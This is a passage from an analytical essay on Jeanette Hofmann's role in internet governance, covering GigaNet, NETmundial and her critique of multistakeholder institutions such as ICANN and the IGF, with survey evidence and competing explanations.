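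The group organised GigaNet's first symposium alongside the first IGF in Athens. It probably took place on 29 October 2006, the day before the forum opened. Mueller dates it to November but also calls it a "day zero" event, held before the opening. The room was small and full, and people from all the stakeholder groups attended. GigaNet's first steering committee took over on 1 April 2007, with Ang as chair and Hofmann as vice-chair for that year. The Internet Governance Project provided the mailing list and website and chaired the programme committee.

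Mueller writes that the academics wanted an independent platform, which led to a "sometimes awkward separation" from civil society NGOs. They debated at length who could join and what role activists and other non-academics should have. The separation made sense for research because scholars need to be free to conclude that the common position a campaign group needs is wrong. It was awkward because many of the academics were also campaigners. Hofmann combined research with policy work, helping to run GigaNet while she advised the UN on the forum that its members studied.

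GigaNet has stayed close to policy. It still holds its annual symposium on the day before the IGF, and its stated aims include research, support for younger scholars, and dialogue with governments, companies and civil society. Its members first concentrated on names, addresses and technical protocols, but now also study online platforms, large-scale data collection and the geopolitics of technology. At the June 2025 symposium in Norway, speakers covered satellite internet, parental controls on social media and India's plans for a digital currency, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #174 Giganet Annual Academic Symposium* (2025).

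### NETmundial and the problem of agreeing on a text

The IGF could discuss the root but not make decisions about it. NETmundial, held in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014, was an attempt to get governments, companies, civil society and engineers to agree on a common text. The immediate cause was Edward Snowden's disclosure of mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. More than 900 people took part.

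Virgilio Almeida chaired the conference, and Hofmann was one of the co-chairs. She also belonged to the high-level committee that oversaw the text and to its editorial board. With Janis Karklins, a Latvian diplomat who had served with her on the first MAG, she ran the session on a "roadmap" for internet governance. NETmundial's *Working Session 2* (2014) has her opening remarks, in which she drew five disputes from more than 400 comments on the draft:

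1. Should the text repeat the Tunis Agenda on the roles of governments, business and civil society, or leave them open?
2. Was enhanced cooperation already happening, or had it yet to start?
3. Did internet governance need new institutions?
4. How could the IGF produce more concrete results and remain an open forum?
5. Should the text set out options for replacing US oversight of the root, or only principles?

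She told speakers that the more specific their suggestions were, the more likely the text was to reflect them. India's representative wanted to leave the question of roles to the UN process that had defined them. Mueller asked for a sentence on keeping ICANN's policy making separate from its technical operations, because he feared that ICANN would gain control of the root before it was accountable.

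Hofmann read out the roadmap on the last evening. According to NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014), the statement left stakeholders' roles open to "flexible" interpretation depending on the issue, which weakened the division of labour agreed in Tunis. It was more definite about the IGF, calling for better outcomes, stable funding, work between annual meetings and a mandate longer than five years. It called for enhanced cooperation as a priority without defining it, and suggested only considering whether new mechanisms were necessary. Almeida stressed that none of this was legally binding.

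In HIIG's *Wrapping up NETmundial* (2014), Hofmann called NETmundial the first time that governments, business and civil society had met internationally on multistakeholder principles and agreed on a joint final document. According to Digital Watch's *Netmundial+5*, she attributed this at a later event to many rounds of drafting and considerable flexibility about how to reach decisions. Her 2024 slides for a meeting of network operators, *NETmundial+10*, describe the statement as the only document in the field so far "agreed by all stakeholders".

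Hofmann's claim of consensus is too strong if it means that everyone agreed. Ermert (2014) reported in *World internet cup in Brazil* that Russia, India and Cuba formally objected. Civil society groups complained that the text was weak on mass surveillance and did not endorse net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic equally. The final wording on surveillance was close to the US government's proposal. *Extracting Lessons from NETmundial*, by APC, a network of civil society groups, calls the meeting a breakthrough but qualifies the word "consensus" because of these objections. The claim is more defensible if it means that all the main groups took part in the drafting and most of their members accepted the result.

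The drafting was also open to criticism. According to the citizen media site Global Voices, participants could watch the drafters but not comment from inside the room. Russia objected to how the organisers had selected the committee. As a member of that committee, Hofmann was defending a process she had helped to control. Even so, outsiders could see who was pressing for which changes, which is rare in treaty negotiations. The guidelines from the 2024 follow-up meeting, which she summarised for the network operators, ask organisers to take account of unequal power among participants.

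## What did she conclude about multistakeholder institutions, and does it hold up?

Hofmann concluded that the multistakeholder approach owes its popularity more to the hopes people attach to it than to its results. In 2004, while representing civil society at WSIS, she still saw cooperation between governments, business and civil society as a possible route to more democratic global policy. By 2016, she was studying that hope as a story that people in internet governance tell about their own work.

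### A search in three periods

Hofmann (2005), in *Internet Governance: Between State Authority and Private Coordination*, described internet governance as a search for legitimate and stable ways to fill a gap in regulation. The gap existed because states had not applied to the internet the principle of sovereignty that governs international telecommunications. Nobody had found a lasting arrangement, but she identified three periods in the previous 15 years when change slowed down:

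1. Until about the mid-1990s, governing the internet meant little more than writing technical standards and administering names and numbers. The IETF was the central forum.
2. After the US government privatised the network, it promoted ICANN as a form of self-governance, open to all and independent of governments. ICANN fell short because the participants could not agree on policy and many did not want to give it authority.
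3. WSIS then moved the debate towards governments. Developing countries and international NGOs joined in and brought up human rights, cultural diversity and unequal access. State intervention lost its bad name, and interest in a multistakeholder approach grew.

The periods show where people argued better than they show who held power. The IETF kept writing standards after ICANN was created, and ICANN kept its role after WSIS. Hofmann was also writing before the Tunis summit, so she could say only that WSIS might have changed the direction of the search.

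About ten years later, Hofmann still saw no agreed model. In *Dismantling and Assembling a Governance Regime*, she wrote that most participants opposed control by an intergovernmental body such as the ITU but had no common plan for an alternative. She considered the IGF, part UN body and part multistakeholder organisation, an established but "somewhat fragile" result of that struggle.

### Democracy beyond the nation state

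A legitimate arrangement would presumably have to be democratic, and many scholars doubt that democracy can work outside the nation state. As Hofmann summarised their case in her 2004 interview with Lovink, the world as a whole lacks the clearly defined body of voters needed for majority rule, the solidarity among them needed for redistribution, and the common language needed for public debate.

She leaned towards the opposite view, on historical grounds. The Greeks designed democracy for city states, and later generations thoroughly rethought it for much larger territorial states, so people might adapt it again. In the version she outlined, anyone who chose to take part in a policy field would have the right to do so, whatever their citizenship. Governments would be one important participant among several. She thought dividing authority among several bodies, as she proposed for the root,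 would limit the control that the internet's architecture and the structure of its industry make possible.

The historical argument shows that democracy can change, but not that it can do without a defined electorate, which territorial states still have. Rights for those who choose to take part also favour people with time, money and good information. This had already happened in ICANN's election, where anyone could join but German speakers were heavily over-represented. Her case for dividing power is stronger because several bodies can check one another even if none is fully democratic, though outsiders may then find it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision.

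### The multistakeholder approach as a "fiction"

Twelve years later, in *Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance*, Hofmann (2016) called the multistakeholder approach a fiction. In the working-paper version, she explained that she meant the concept makes a messy and ambiguous reality look coherent, not that anyone had invented something that doesn't exist.

She also called the concept "performative", meaning that describing the world in a certain way changes how people act in it. For example, if an organisation describes its participants as stakeholder groups and gives each group some seats, people who want a seat must organise as a group, even if they had little in common before. In Hofmann's account, the multistakeholder concept works like this on a larger scale. It sets goals and standards that people who identify with it struggle to meet, and some of these may be impossible to meet.

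She set out the argument again in a shorter, updated chapter, *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (2020). She drew on the historian Hayden White's idea that accounts of real events follow the same plots as novels. She classed the multistakeholder story as a romance, in which people struggle for the greater good and have reason to hope for success. The story begins with a real problem, that rules made between governments affect people who have no say in them, and presents cooperation among stakeholders as the solution. She thought the story was credible more because of this problem and the appeal of its goals than because of any record of success.

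According to the research she reviewed, most case studies report disappointing results. She cites Pattberg and Widerberg's survey of sustainable development partnerships, which found that most had failed to create new global norms, improve the application of existing rules or involve marginalised groups much more. But much of this research concerns environmental policy, so although it gives reason to doubt the multistakeholder approach in general, it is weak evidence about how well the internet's institutions perform.

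### Global representation

Hofmann found three promises in the story. The first is that everyone affected by global rules will have a voice in making them. She tested this promise on the IGF. The Tunis Agenda divided the forum's participants into governments, businesses, civil society and intergovernmental organisations. Civil society groups and engineers objected that these categories misrepresented them. The categories matter because they determine each group's share of seats on committees and workshop panels.

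The stakeholder categories also fit people's opinions badly. Governments disagree among themselves, and so do civil society groups, although civil society has been the keenest supporter of representation by stakeholder group. Hofmann quotes Milton Mueller, who wrote that participants spent "countless hours" holding the groups together and negotiating the boundaries between them. She concluded that the categories don't naturally match the differences in people's opinions and that participants have to keep re-creating them.

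The disputes are real, but it is less clear that the story causes them. The categories decide who gets a seat, so people have a reason to fight over them whether or not they believe in global representation. Some disputes also get settled. For example, the technical community now has its own share of places on the forum's advisory group, equal to those of business and civil society.

### Democratic policy making

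The second promise is to make global policy more democratic, and Hofmann's example is ICANN. She concedes that people at ICANN never use the word "democracy". But the US government asked for representation, openness and transparency in its 1998 plan for the organisation, and ICANN claims in its guide for newcomers to place individuals, industry, non-commercial interests and governments "on an equal level".

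ICANN's most formal policy process has at least 15 steps. Participants identify an issue, go through rounds of reports and public comment, and send a recommendation to the board. The board makes the final decision, with advice from ICANN's staff, whom Hofmann calls "a very influential but informal filter". She found it remarkable that participants fought for a better version of the approach instead of concluding from this that it was wrong.

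Her evidence for that fight is the negotiations over the Empowered Community, the mechanism through which ICANN's constituent groups can jointly reject budgets or remove directors. She says it was "created in 2019", but the date appears to be wrong, since the mechanism came out of the reforms that accompanied the end of US oversight in 2016. Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, also date the end of ICANN's latest constitutional reconstruction to 2016, though they don't mention the Empowered Community by name.

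The wrong date does not affect her argument, but the new powers qualify it by making the board more answerable to the participants than it was when Hofmann sat on the Nominating Committee. However, the powers to reject a budget or dismiss a director do not let participants write policy, so she is right that the board makes the final decisions on policy.

### Better results

The third promise is that wider participation will bring in more expertise and so produce better policy. At the IGF, participants disagreed about what would count as a result. Some wanted recommendations, while others thought the discussion itself was the point. In 2012 a UN working group suggested as a compromise that the forum take up specific policy questions and document the range of opinion on each. Hofmann noted that people tend to judge the forum by its procedures, and that nobody had yet studied its impact empirically.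 She thought that diversity makes an outcome more legitimate but also harder to reach.

If nobody has measured the forum's impact, however, we don't know that it is poor. Hofmann goes further than this evidence allows when she concludes that the multistakeholder approach is "less a regulatory approach than an end in itself".

*Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites* (Pohle, 2016) gives a more favourable account. Pohle, who worked at the same Berlin research centre as Hofmann, studied a UN working group that met four times in 2013 and 2014 to clarify "enhanced cooperation", the vague phrase from Tunis. She used documents, online observation and interviews with some members and observers. She argues that such groups can produce valid results without binding decisions. Participants succeed by persuading others to adopt a certain view of the problem, and secure that view by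 getting it into a text or a procedure. Counting only decisions would miss this influence. But Pohle adds that the influence is often temporary, because people can ignore the text or abolish the procedure.

*Between coordination and regulation* (Hofmann, Katzenbach and Gollatz, 2017) also supports a broader idea of results, because it distinguishes governance from regulation. Regulation is a deliberate attempt, by a public or private body, to influence how others behave. Governance is "reflexive coordination", which begins when a routine becomes a problem and people have to reconsider it. For example, email companies that filter spam every day are coordinating. If their filters begin to block legitimate mail and they meet to rethink their methods, that is governance, while a law that fines spammers is regulation. By this definition, the IGF could contribute to governance without producing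 a rule. But the definition is so broad that almost any serious discussion of a shared problem might qualify.

### How strong is her evidence?

Hofmann based the 2020 chapter on a literature review and her long experience as a participant. That experience is valuable because much of what she describes, such as the effort of keeping stakeholder groups together, hardly appears in official documents. But readers can't check it as they could check interviews or a defined set of texts. She also chose ICANN and the IGF to illustrate the effects of the three promises, so readers can't tell from these two cases how common those effects are.

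Hofmann acknowledged, but only in general terms, that academics had helped to create the story and should examine their own part in it. For example, she cited the NETmundial statement as a sign of the approach's rise without mentioning that she co-chaired the meeting.

A more serious difficulty is that it is hard to say what would prove her wrong. The story has shaped conduct whether an institution lives up to the ideal or falls short and people keep trying. The best evidence against her would be participants who gave up on the ideal when it failed, or who claimed to support it only to keep their seats.

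### Do the participants believe in it?

Jongen and Scholte collected data that bear on Hofmann's thesis, though they did not set out to test it. In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed 529 people active in internet governance and asked them to rate their confidence in several institutions from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). The "insiders" were ICANN's directors, staff and participants. The "informed outsiders" were regular IGF participants who took no part in ICANN.

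| Institution | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional address registries | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| IGF | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Own national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| ITU | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Within ICANN, staff and directors had the most confidence in the organisation, at 3.11 and 3.00, while other participants averaged 2.45. Civil society participants scored 2.39, about the same as business. Jongen and Scholte had expected groups with more influence to have more confidence, but found no such pattern. That fits Hofmann's observation that participants still believe in the approach despite its democratic failings. But a score between moderate and high falls short of the "high degree of belief and loyalty" that she thought the approach demanded. The survey may also overstate confidence, because people who had lost it may have left.

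The comparison between institutions fits her thesis less well. Hofmann calls the IGF the epitome of the multistakeholder approach, so if the multistakeholder story were the main source of confidence, people should have a lot of confidence in it. But even regular IGF participants had more confidence in the IETF, which reserves no seats for stakeholder groups and writes standards that companies use every day. Practical results may therefore matter more to participants than she allows. Jongen and Scholte point to another pattern, in which confidence falls as the role of governments grows, and their figures are consistent with both explanations.

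They also drew on a survey of 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations. Almost half gave no opinion on ICANN. The story has not reached many people outside, however persuasive it is to insiders.

### Mueller's explanation: interests

Mueller, who helped found GigaNet with Hofmann, also thought that participation had almost become an end in itself, but he blamed institutional self-interest. In *ICANN, Inc.*, Mueller (2009) complained of "participatory evangelism" at ICANN, the IGF and similar bodies, which he said answered every criticism by inviting more people to take part. He distinguished between expressing views and having them influence decisions.

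Mueller listed four ways to hold an organisation to account. People can vote its leaders out, leave for a competitor, appeal to an outside authority or voice their opinions. Voice is the weakest, because leaders can ignore it unless one of the other three backs it. ICANN offered many opportunities for voice, but it had no voting members, no real competitor and little outside supervision. He argued that participation could therefore take the place of accountability, and that it made ICANN look legitimate while the board remained free to act as it chose. One of his examples was that ICANN had replaced the user elections with the Nominating Committee and an advisory committee.

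His argument has less force against the IGF, which makes no binding decisions to be held accountable for. Sceptics of the IGF say instead that taking part may have no effect, and Hofmann counts Mueller among them. But she also notes his suggestion that the forum could help establish that authority over the internet is widely distributed. His view is not entirely independent support for her thesis, because her account of the forum's categories relies partly on his.

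Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, likewise warn that the concept is underdeveloped and that people can use it to hide or advance particular interests. Interests explain well why ICANN's board welcomed comments more readily than limits on its power. Hofmann's thesis better explains why people with little power keep taking part. The two explanations are compatible. Hofmann herself came close to Mueller's explanation in a short statement in a booklet by Lahmann, Otto and colleagues (2017), where she wrote that officials often speak of consensus, but that powerful and less powerful players are negotiating over real conflicts of interest.

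### The UN's 20-year review

When the UN General Assembly reviewed WSIS in December 2025, it made the IGF permanent, kept its secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. It called on the forum to report its outcomes to other UN bodies and asked those bodies to take them into account. It also wanted more participation from developing countries and a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders could take part. The next high-level review is due in 2035, according to Digital Watch.

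The decision removes one source of the fragility Hofmann described, because the forum no longer depends on periodic renewal. But it does not settle whether the forum works. Governments praised steps towards "more substantive outcomes" without defining an outcome or citing any measure of the forum's effects. They also called for wider participation, conceding that global representation is still incomplete after 20 years.

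All this is consistent with Hofmann's view that the approach can thrive without proof of results, but it is weak support. Governments may find the forum useful as a place to talk, or may have wanted to avoid a fight over closing it. The forum must now report every year to a UN commission on its progress in widening participation and producing more substantive outcomes, which could eventually provide better evidence. If other UN bodies record how they use those outcomes, researchers can begin to trace the forum's influence.
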